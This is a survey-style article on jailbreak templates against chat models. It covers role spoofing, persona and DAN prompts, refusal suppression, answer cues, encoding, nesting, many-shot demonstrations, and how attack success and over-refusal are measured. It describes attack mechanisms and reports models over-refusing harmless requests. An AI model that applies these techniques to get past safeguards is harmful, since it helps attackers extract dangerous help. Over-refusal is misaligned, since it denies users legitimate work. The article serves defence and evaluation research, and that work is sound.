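# Defences against jailbreak templates in language models, and how the make-up of the context changes their effect

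## What a jailbreak template is and how refusal is measured

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. A jailbreak template is a reusable text with a slot for a harmful request. A model that would refuse the request on its own may answer it inside the template. In *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, a survey of the early literature, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) called this class of attack "template completion" and separated it from attacks that need access to a model's internals and attacks in which a second model writes the prompt. Templates are easy to spread because anyone who has the text can reuse it. Reuse also helps defenders, who can look for the wording around the slot because it stays much the same when the request changes.

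### How a chat model reads its input

A language model receives the separate messages in a chat as one long sequence of tokens, the word-pieces that software cuts text into. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a set of formatting rules called a chat template (unrelated to a jailbreak template) joins the messages and puts reserved marker tokens at the boundaries, along with the name of a role. The system role is for the operator's standing instructions, the user role for what the person types, and the assistant role for the model's replies. Text returned by a tool, such as a web page, usually has its own role.

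Models learn to treat these roles differently during post-training, when a developer turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) explains that system text is authoritative because the training data never includes a system prompt that orders something bad. Assistant text is mostly the model's own output, which training keeps within limits. User and tool text comes from outside and may contain anything, including harmful requests.

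Models can mistake the source of a passage, even though users cannot type the reserved markers that separate roles. A model could always find the true source by looking back to the last marker, but Edelman and colleagues found that models also go by a passage's style, its meaning, and any text that resembles the format. They planted imitation user messages in tool output and gave six commercial models simulated office tasks. The models followed the planted instructions at 63% to 104% of the rate at which they followed the same instructions from the real user. The experiment tested agent hijacking rather than jailbreaks, but anyone who can add text to the sequence could exploit the same weakness.

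Earlier text also changes the answer through in-context learning. A model predicts each token from everything before it, so it can pick up a pattern from that text with no change to its weights. Ackerman and Panickssery give the example of a prompt that pairs English words with their French translations, after which the model translates the next English word. An attack called many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same effect, using a long run of examples in which an assistant answers harmful requests, which can set a pattern for the model to follow.

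### Where refusal comes from

In safety training, developers teach a model to refuse mainly by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding it for declining such requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a mechanism by which the model identifies a request as harmful and then refuses it.

A model can identify a request as harmful and still not refuse it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, reviews the evidence on this from models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in a model's activations that controlled refusal. Removing it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. Later work found many such directions. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness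 from a direction for refusal, and showed that a model's activations can still mark a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

Refusal can also change without a jailbreak. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary conversation with settings in which the model can use a tool. The models kept much of the information about harmfulness in both settings, but their threshold for refusing differed. Much of the change appeared as soon as the tool was available, before anyone told the model to use it. A template may therefore succeed without hiding the harm from the model, and a defence that only improves recognition of harm could leave the problem unfixed.

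### Three ways to compose a context

The adversarial context is everything an attacker puts into the model's input around the harmful request. Its composition is which parts it contains, in what proportions and in what order.

An attacker can surround a request with added instructions, such as a roleplay, a fictional frame or rules about how to reply, sometimes without changing the request itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, isolated the effect of these instructions while studying requests with disguised characters. They sent each request plain, then inside the attack template with nothing disguised, then inside the template with the characters altered. The models became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and on two of the four models the template caused the loss, not the disguise.

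An attacker can instead add example exchanges before the request. Each example, called a demonstration or shot, pairs a request with the assistant's supposed answer. This works through in-context learning and needs no instruction to the model. Results vary considerably by model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put twenty harmful demonstrations in front of 50 requests. The success rate rose from 24% to 44% on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, stayed at zero on Llama 2-7B, and reached 2% on Qwen3-8B.

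The remaining option is to place the request among harmless tasks in a longer piece of ordinary work. This context need not contain persuasion or bad examples. It changes what share of the input is harmful and where the harmful part appears. Real templates often combine these methods (a roleplay script may include sample dialogue, for instance), so the success rate of a whole template does not show which part made the model comply.

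### Where a defence can act

A defence on the input text acts before the model processes the prompt. It may block the prompt, reword it, strip out imitation role markers or add safety instructions to the system prompt. A defence in the weights trains the model further, for example on jailbreak attempts followed by proper refusals. A defence on the activations works while the model runs, either pushing the activations in a chosen direction or classifying them with a small classifier called a probe. A defence on the output checks the answer before the user sees it. Guard models are classifiers, separate from the main model, that screen the input, the output or both.

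Papers label these places differently. Mazeika and colleagues divide defences into system-level ones, which add safeguards around the model without changing it, and model-level ones, which change the model. Yi and colleagues divide them into prompt-level and model-level defences. They count a second model that monitors the output as model-level, while Mazeika and colleagues would call it system-level.

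An input filter has to recognise a harmful request inside whatever text surrounds it. An output filter can ignore that text, but Mazeika and colleagues point out that a jailbroken model may encode its answer, which can hide it from the filter. These weaknesses are a reason to combine defences, as companies do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes trained refusals, classifiers around the model (some of which read its activations), and offline detection of abuse.

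### Refusal rate, compliance rate and attack success rate

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines, and the compliance rate is one minus the refusal rate. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, as classified by a judge. The compliance rate and the attack success rate can differ because some answers are neither refusals nor harmful help.

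Suppose a researcher puts 100 harmful requests into one template and sorts the answers by hand:

| What the answer does | Answers | Declines? | Gives harmful help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines and stops | 55 | Yes | No |
| Declines, then supplies the harmful detail anyway | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Repeats the request, wanders off or says nothing useful | 25 | No | No |
| Supplies the harmful help | 15 | No | Yes |

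The refusal rate is 60%, the compliance rate 40% and the attack success rate 20%. If a defence turns the 25 useless answers into plain refusals, the refusal rate rises to 85%, but the attacker gets as much harmful help as before.

Mixed answers like those in the second row occur in practice. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, label any combination of refusing and answering a "partial refusal". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a related pattern, in which the model declined to name an injection dose and then gave procedural detail about making an injection safer. The refusal rate also depends on how refusal is defined. Annotators in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) were told to count an answer as a refusal whenever it withheld the core information, however helpful it sounded. By that rule, the 25 useless answers count as refusals and the five mixed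 ones as compliance, so the same 100 answers give a refusal rate of 80%.

The gap can be far larger than in this example. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models and scored the answers in several ways. Attacks that translated the request into a less common language succeeded 96.0% of the time when success meant the absence of stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when it meant a specific and convincing answer. The researchers read 50 of the answers from Vicuna and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

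The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Many studies count a request as a success if any one of several answers passes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so an attack that works on 1% of attempts has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90. Nguyen and colleagues also sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2. With one answer per request, none counted as a success under the rubric. With 100 answers per request, at least one did for half of the requests, though the output included incoherent and unrelated text. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens generated could shift the success rate by up to 30% when the judge only matched phrases. Attack success rates from different papers are rarely comparable unless the number of attempts, the settings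 and the judge all match.

### Judges and request sets

Most studies use an automatic judge instead of reading thousands of answers by hand. The crudest is the phrase matching described above. A classifier judge is a model fine-tuned only to judge answers, such as the one that Mazeika and colleagues built from Llama 2 13B. Their classifier counts a clear attempt as a success even if, say, the malicious code in the answer contains errors, because the aim is to measure the tested model's safeguards and not its skill. It is also common to prompt a general language model to grade the answer. Under StrongREJECT, a widely used rubric of this kind, the grading model first decides whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8. Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above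 0.5 as a success, so an answer rated 3 on both scales, which scores at most 0.5, does not count.

Some judges agree with people more often than others. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on 400 answers that human annotators had labelled. JADES, which splits the request into smaller questions and scores each, agreed with the annotators 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT's rubric 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. On a harder set without any refusals, the single-verdict judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench had a precision of 64.7%, meaning that annotators considered about a third of the "successes" it reported to be failures. Such errors inflate the attack success rate. JADES's lead calls for a little caution because the team behind it also built the set of 400, but it came first on the harder set as well.

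Three sets of requests recur in this literature. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only. AdvBench is an older collection of harmful requests, which many studies cut to 50 to remove near-duplicates. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

### Why over-refusal belongs beside every gain

A model can score perfectly on harmful requests by refusing everything, so XSTest measures over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the test's safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%, including questions about killing characters in video games. Adding a safety prompt to a Mistral model made it safer but raised full refusals of safe prompts from 0.8% to 9.6%. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) lists HarmBench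 for harmful compliance and XSTest for over-refusal as complementary tests.

Judging a defence requires knowing both how the model responds to harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones. Anthropic reported both for Claude Fable 5.1. Without a system prompt, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused no benign ones. With the claude.ai app's system prompt, harmless responses rose to 99.53% and refusals of benign requests to 0.34%, which looks like a good trade-off. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave no matching figure for harmless requests, but warned that the safeguards as a whole would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

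The harmless requests also need to go through the same template as the harmful ones, and XSTest's plain questions do not cover this. Zhang and colleagues tested it on four small open models, using requests with disguised characters inside an attack template. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of the harmful requests and 99% of the harmless ones, compared with 92% and 10% in plain text. Under the same disguise, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests but only 30% of the harmless ones, so it was still responding to what the request asked for. A test that sent only harmful requests would have ranked Llama as the safer of the two. With a different disguise, Llama's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests differed by 18 points, so its complete failure to distinguish them was specific to the first disguise.

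## Template families found in collections of real attacks

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people have shared jailbreak templates on forums, chat servers and websites. Researchers have collected these templates, run contests to produce more, and sorted the results into families of templates that work on the model in the same way, whatever their wording. Studies draw the boundaries between families differently, but most of the templates they describe fit into six families.

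### Six ways of acting on the model

Persona and roleplay templates give the model a character to play, usually one not bound by the model's own rules. The character may be a person, such as a criminal or an expert, or an imaginary AI system, and a refusal would break the role. Some templates instead tell the model that it is running in a special mode with extra permissions. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) treats such claims as a separate family, privilege escalation, though the two are hard to tell apart.

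Fictional and professional framing changes the apparent purpose of a request, for example by making it part of a story or of academic research, but not the content the attacker wants. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence, explains why these templates are hard to filter. The text reads as ordinary, coherent language, so there is no odd formatting to detect, and a filter that judges intent must interpret a passage the attacker wrote to mislead it.

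Refusal suppression and answer cues both control how the reply is worded. Refusal suppression forbids the phrases that models normally use to decline. An answer cue makes the reply open as if the model had already agreed, after which a refusal is unlikely.

Planted demonstrations are the invented example exchanges described earlier, including the long runs used in many-shot jailbreaking.

Encoding and translation change the form of a request so that it no longer looks like the requests in the safety training data. This family includes ciphers, deliberate misspellings and less common languages. These attacks can only work on a model that can read the altered text.

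Nesting templates place a harmful request among harmless tasks, or split it into parts that each look innocent. Giarrusso and colleagues call this family "cognitive overload" because they theorise that the extra material draws the model's attention away from its safety constraints.

### The first large collection

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of jailbreaks shared online. They gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They classed 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mainly because users had tagged them that way. Three people then labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost completely.

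One study measured how similar each pair of jailbreaks was, character by character, and ran a clustering algorithm on the results. This produced 131 groups, over 90% of which had fewer than nine prompts. The earliest and most widely spread of the large groups centred on DAN, a character who supposedly did not have to follow ChatGPT's rules. The group's first prompt appeared in January 2023. Prompts in other groups added false claims of special access, orders to disregard earlier instructions, or a second character who always contradicts the first.

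Clustering by wording mostly finds copies and edits of the same text, so a cluster is narrower than a family as the term is used here. "DAN" is among the top keywords of at least four of the 11 largest clusters, so those clusters probably contain variations on one persona template.

The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of the other prompts. Most were close in meaning to harmless prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. Shen and colleagues concluded that the two would be hard to separate with a filter based on meaning.

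They also tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups on six models, using 390 questions across 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. On GPT-3.5, the average attack success rate was 68.5%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%. These figures overstate the templates' effect, since five of the six models answered between 41% and 60% of the questions without a jailbreak. This was partly because the set included legal and financial questions that models often answer. On questions about political lobbying, some models answered less often with a template than without one, because the template itself triggered refusals.

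After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the tested prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. But when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, their success rate on the new version rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. OpenAI had not described the safeguard, but it seems to have depended heavily on known wording, and a defence of that kind can block one template while others in the same family still work.

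### Two explanations for why templates work

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and much of the later literature uses their terms.

One explanation for why jailbreak templates work is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt in which the safe reply goes against the other two aims. Roleplay, refusal suppression and answer cues all fit this explanation.

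The other failure mode is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from a far wider range of text in its initial training than in its safety training, so it may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Encoding and translation are the obvious examples, and Wei and colleagues also include nesting.

The researchers tested these ideas with controls, which few studies of shared templates do. On 32 harmful requests, an answer cue got harmful answers from GPT-4 22% of the time. When they replaced the cue with a plain greeting, the figure fell to 6%. Refusal suppression worked on 25% of requests, and on none when they reversed its rules. The samples are small (eight requests against zero in the second comparison), but the results suggest that the content of the instructions mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

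The results for encoding fit mismatched generalisation well, where a model gains capabilities that its safety training does not cover. One common encoding worked on 34% of requests against GPT-4 but only 3% against the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to decode the input.

Combining techniques was much more effective than using one. A template that combined answer cues, refusal suppression and encoding with several other elements worked on 94% of the requests against GPT-4, while none of those three techniques worked on more than 34% alone.

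Results on Anthropic's Claude v1.3 show the limits of training against one family. A popular roleplay template worked on 75% of requests against GPT-4 but on none against Claude. Wei and colleagues thought that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful roleplay. Claude also refused a harmless request inside the same templates, which is over-refusal. At least one other attack still succeeded on each of the 32 requests.

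### What later work changed

Both explanations are still in use, but they remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the commercial models they tested. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the specific reasons for these failures as poorly understood, and tried to refine the account by examining which domains of language each stage of training covers. The activation studies described earlier give some support to the competing objectives explanation, since they found that a model's activations can mark a request as harmful even when the model does not refuse it.

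The balance between families also seems to have shifted. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sorted single-message attacks into four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms, assigning each attack to its dominant mechanism. They then ran 11 attacks on eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. Roleplay and similar templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encoding, direct orders to override the rules and small changes to the text were all between 12.0% and 14.9%, little higher than the 11.1% for plain requests.

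The figure for encoding may be low because safety training now covers encoded text, or because the models failed to decode it, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in 2023. The benchmark cannot show which explanation is right.

Its figures are also rough. In a check against human labels, the automatic judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe. That error rate must have been lower in the main run, where the judge flagged only 18.7% of all answers to attacks, but by an unknown amount. It may also differ between families, because unusual formats are harder to judge. The gap of about 20 points between roleplay and encoding is large enough to take seriously, but the differences within each cluster are too small to rank the families in it.

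Three of the larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak attacks than to plain requests. They may have learned to recognise the look of a jailbreak and refuse it regardless of the request inside, as Claude v1.3 apparently did with roleplay. The researchers could not rule out that the models misunderstood the prompts or that the judge made errors. Testing harmless requests with the same attacks would help to settle the question.

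### Annotated conversations and the mixing of families

Giarrusso and colleagues let their annotators give each template several labels, while most collections give only one, so their study better shows how people combine techniques. They asked 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Each student had a two-hour session, and the nine tasks ranged from eliciting harmful information to extracting a hidden word from the system prompt. The sessions produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, with about three adversarial messages in each. The attack succeeded in 185 conversations (13.6%).

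The researchers labelled the conversations by hand using seven families, and most conversations received several labels. The counts for the seven families total 2,296, or about 1.8 families per conversation that used any technique. Roleplay was the most common component of combined attacks, with 331 occurrences, 240 of which had an imaginary AI system as the character. Orders to ignore earlier context came next with 244, followed by harmless-looking framing with 240.

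| Family in the study | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (includes planted demonstrations) | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict (includes refusal suppression and answer cues) | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
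| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

A further 51 conversations relied on trigger text that other researchers had found by automated search. These had the highest success rate, at 23.5%.

In the table, using some technique worked better than using none, and no family was far ahead of the rest on this model. The table is not a reliable ranking of the families. Its rows overlap, so a success that combined roleplay with an answer cue counts in two of them. Students chose their own techniques, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty (one that involved breaking an arbitrary rule had a success rate of 48%), so a family that students happened to use on easy tasks will look strong. The data poisoning row is also broader than planted demonstrations, since it includes attacks that escalate gradually over several messages.

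The study also tested whether the labels help detect jailbreaks. GPT-5 read the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks and recognised 65.9% of them as attempts, or 78.0% when its prompt included the taxonomy. The test contained no harmless conversations, so it did not measure the false alarm rate. GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques. Even with the taxonomy, it found on average only about a quarter of the families that the annotators had marked.

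### Which part carries the request

If most attacks are mixtures, it makes sense to classify the parts instead of the whole. The research organisation FAR.AI did this for a test that found large differences between commercial models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, list 67 parts, which they call primitives, and sort them by the job each one does in the attack:

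- Core strategies (23) carry the harmful request and can work as an attack on their own. An example is an unfinished technical document in which the missing passage is what the attacker wants.
- Augmentations (21) strengthen an attack without carrying the request. They include a persona in the system prompt, planted demonstrations, refusal suppression and appeals to false authority.
- Transformations (17) change the form of the content, for instance by encoding it or turning text into an image.
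- Follow-ups (6) are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first reply, usually to ask for more detail.

This scheme divides attacks differently from the six families. A persona can be an augmentation added to almost any attack, which may explain why roleplay turned up so often in the Italian study. The scheme also shows where each part enters the context. A persona may be in the system prompt and demonstrations in the message history, while the request is usually in the user's last message. A filter that reads only that message would miss much of the attack.

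Timm and colleagues estimate that their parts allow more than 100 million valid combinations, even with at most one transformation in each, which is too many for any developer to collect and block one at a time. FAR.AI mostly rewrote public templates for its test instead of copying them, because it expected providers to have patched the exact texts. The list covers only fixed templates, not attacks that adjust to the target's replies.

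### Why one template cannot stand for a family

Papers often report the success rate of a single template or setting as though it described the whole attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured what this hides, using an attack in which a second model writes the jailbreak and revises it over up to three rounds. The second model follows one of three templates, which direct it to use roleplay, logical argument or an appeal to authority. The researchers ran all three against two small open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench.

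| After three rounds | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 53% | 61% |
| Logical argument | 55% | 64% |
| Appeal to authority | 69% | 75% |
| At least one of the three | 88% | 93% |

The last row, the union, is the share of requests on which at least one template succeeded. It exceeds the success rate of the best single template by 19 percentage points on Mistral and 18 on Qwen.

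A small invented example shows why this matters for defence. Suppose a researcher tries three templates from one family on ten requests:

| Template | Requests it succeeds on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| B | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 50% |
| C | 1, 2, 9 | 30% |
| Union of A, B and C | 1 to 9 | 90% |

A paper that reports only template A gives a success rate of 60%, but an attacker who tries all three templates gets answers to nine of the ten requests. If the developer blocks A completely, B and C still work on eight of the ten, so the defence protects only request 3. Measured on A alone, the same defence would look like a full solution, because the success rate falls from 60% to zero.

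The best result can also be far from typical. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal propose measuring this as the best success rate minus the mean, divided by the best, so zero means that all the templates did equally well. For the invented templates, it is (60 − 46.7)/60, or about 0.22. In the real test on Mistral, it was 0.425 across every template and number of rounds. For a different attack, which teaches the model a made-up code, it was at least 0.80 on all three models tested. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting of that attack succeeded on 17% of requests, while at least one of its 36 settings succeeded on 43%.

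Trying three templates also means making three attempts, which raises the success rate by itself, and the paper does not separate the two effects. If the three templates had succeeded independently, at least one would have worked on about 93% of requests on Mistral and 96% on Qwen, slightly above the real figures. So the results do not prove that each template has its own set of vulnerable requests. Running the best template three times would have been a useful comparison. The practical point for defenders holds either way, because a real attacker can both switch templates and retry.

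### Selection and cause

A public collection contains what people chose to share. In the data from Shen and colleagues, 79% of the accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, and prompts that failed to spread usually disappeared soon afterwards. Templates that worked or became famous had more chances to be collected. Some effective templates may be missing because their users kept them private. Members of one Discord group asked each other not to post its prompts publicly, to avoid detection, and those prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit.

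Researchers often make a further selection when they choose which templates to test. Wei and colleagues took the most popular templates from a sharing site, and the MLCommons team picked the settings that had worked best in trials. A broader sample can give very different results. *PrompTrend* (2025), which tracked jailbreaks across online communities, reports success rates of 2.8% for those from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub. The models and tests differ, so these rates cannot be compared directly with the 68.5% that Shen and colleagues found on GPT-3.5, but they suggest that famous templates may not be typical.

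Logs of ordinary use avoid some of this selection but make jailbreaks harder to identify. For *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) assembled 2.2 million conversations from public datasets, including two hacking events, and found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than normal chats. However, they counted a conversation as an attempt whenever an automatic classifier rated the user's text as toxic. This method would miss a polite professional framing and could count someone merely swearing at the chatbot as an attacker, so the finding is weak evidence about templates.

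Even a complete collection would not show which technique makes a template succeed, because many templates combine techniques. For example, the success rate of a template that uses both roleplay and an answer cue is recorded under roleplay, even if the persona had no effect.

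## Experiments that mix harmful and harmless examples

Templates combine several techniques, and planted demonstrations are the easiest to study separately. A researcher can count them, swap harmful ones for harmless ones and change their order while keeping the final request the same.

### The many-shot power law

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) measured how the share of harmful answers changes as the number of harmful demonstrations grows. On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, five demonstrations had no effect and 256 worked consistently. The share was still rising with prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. All of these models date from 2023. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company briefed other developers and added safeguards before publication.

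The researchers found that the effect of extra demonstrations followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n demonstrations)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer, which falls as the answer becomes more likely. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the value falls as n grows, and K is a floor. If K is zero and both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line, with its intercept set by C and its slope by α. Anil and colleagues used likelihoods because a count of harmful answers shows no change while such answers are still very rare.

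Take an invented case in which the harmful answer is a single word, C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is zero:

| Demonstrations | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 64 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 60.7% |

If a defence doubles C to 16, the attacker needs 256 demonstrations to reach 36.8%, four times as many as before. If it instead halves α to 0.25, the attacker needs 4,096. A higher intercept therefore delays the attack, but a flatter slope can make it impractical. The fine-tuning that Anil and colleagues tried mostly raised the intercept.

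Results on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, followed the same kind of curve. This suggests that many-shot jailbreaking relies on ordinary in-context learning, so it would be hard to remove without damaging an ability users want. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes, so they needed fewer demonstrations.

The range of topics in the demonstrations mattered as well as their number. When the final request concerned deception, demonstrations only about discrimination failed to produce harmful answers, but demonstrations drawn from all the categories except deception worked as well as the standard mixture.

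### Demonstrations as evidence

One possible explanation for these results is that each demonstration gives the model evidence about what kind of text it is continuing. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) builds a formula on this idea as an alternative to the power law. In tests on small GPT-2 models, the formula was as accurate as existing ones. It has separate terms for the prior probability the model assigns to a behaviour and for how efficiently the model learns from examples. When Arora and colleagues trained models to suppress a behaviour, the formula predicted when demonstrations would bring it back.

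*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) extends the idea to mixed contexts in models that accept images and text. In its theory, the model starts with a bias towards safe behaviour. Each harmful demonstration adds evidence for answering harmfully, and each harmless one counts against it. Demonstrations on similar subjects add less evidence because they partly repeat one another, which is consistent with the failure of the discrimination-only set.

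If the theory also holds for text models, adding harmless demonstrations should make a model refuse more often. But they could plausibly make it refuse less often, since they also show an assistant doing what it is asked.

### Three hypotheses about a mixed context

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, set these possibilities against each other. The assistant complies in all of their demonstrations, and only the harmfulness of the request differs. With N_h harmful and N_b harmless demonstrations in the context, they considered three hypotheses:

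- Total count: the model learns a general rule that the assistant complies, so only the sum N_h + N_b matters.
- Harmful count: only N_h matters, because the model already answers harmless requests and learns nothing new from seeing more of them.
- Joint count: both numbers matter. Harmless demonstrations may raise compliance with a later harmful request, which is called amplification, or lower it, which is called dilution.

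Dai and Patel tested Gemma-4-31B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, all open-weight models. The 1,404 harmful test requests came from HarmBench and two similar collections, and none of them appeared among the demonstrations. The harmless demonstrations in the main tests came from a collection of general conversations. They inserted the demonstrations as earlier turns of the chat, with the harmless ones first, and cut each to 2,000 characters. They ran every request with two random draws of demonstrations, giving 2,808 answers per setting. WildGuard, an open classifier, classified each answer as a refusal or not.

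### Testing the total count

To test the total-count hypothesis, Dai and Patel held the total number of demonstrations fixed, at values between 4 and 128, and varied the harmful share from zero to 100% in five steps. If only the total matters, compliance should be the same at every step. A chi-squared test measures how far the results depart from that expectation.

Suppose a model receives 100 requests at each of five steps and complies with 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 of them. The average is 30, so equal rates would give 30 compliant answers and 70 refusals at each step. The test squares each difference from the expected count, divides by that count and adds up the results. The compliant answers contribute 8.3 and the refusals 3.6, for a total of 11.9. If the true rates were equal, a total at least this high would occur by chance about 1.8% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold but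 above the 0.83% that Dai and Patel required because they ran six tests per model.

Gemma, Llama and OLMo passed this stricter threshold at every total, and their compliance generally rose with the share of harmful demonstrations. The total-count hypothesis is therefore wrong for these three models. The result also held when the harmless demonstrations were rewrites of the harmful ones with the same sentence structure and a similar length, so differences in length or style are unlikely to explain it.

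The evidence for GPT-OSS is much weaker. The model passed at four of the six totals in the main test, but at none when the harmless demonstrations were rewrites. Its compliance stayed low whatever the mixture, so there was little variation to explain.

### Dilution and amplification

To choose between the other two hypotheses, Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. They then fitted a logistic regression, where P is the probability that the model complies:

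logit P = b0 + b1 log(N_h + 1) + b2 log(N_b + 1)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P). If b2 is zero, harmless demonstrations make no difference and the harmful-count hypothesis holds. A negative b2 means dilution and a positive one means amplification.

| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | b2 | Odds multiplied by, for 32 harmless demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
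| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 0.50 | Dilution |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 0.54 | Dilution |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | 0.96 | Not significant |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 1.12 | Slight amplification |

The fourth column follows from b2, assuming natural logarithms. For Gemma, going from 0 to 32 harmless demonstrations raises log(N_b + 1) from 0 to log 33, or about 3.50. Multiplying by b2 (−0.201) gives −0.70, and e^(−0.70) is about 0.50, so the odds of complying roughly halve. A compliance rate of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, would fall to about 33%, or odds of 0.5 to 1.

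Because the formula uses a logarithm, each further demonstration has less effect than the one before. The first harmless demonstration lowers Gemma's odds by 13%, but once the context has 32 of them, it takes another 33 to lower the odds by 13% again.

For GPT-OSS, the same calculation gives an increase in compliance from 10% to only about 11%. The effect is statistically significant (p = 0.011), but the regression used about 42,000 answers, enough to detect very small differences. Dai and Patel suggest that OpenAI trained the model to resist harmful demonstrations but not mixtures, though they could not check this.

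Some mixtures made Llama safer than it was with no demonstrations. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, its compliance was 10.5 points below its rate without demonstrations, a drop that an evaluation using only harmful demonstrations would not have shown. Compliance was 7 points above that rate with 32 of each, and 17 points above it with 48 harmful and 16 harmless.

One weakness of the regression is that adding harmless demonstrations also makes the context longer. The tests with a fixed total show that content matters, but not how much of b2 is due to content rather than length. A control with the same amount of meaningless text would have helped to separate the two.

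### Order effects

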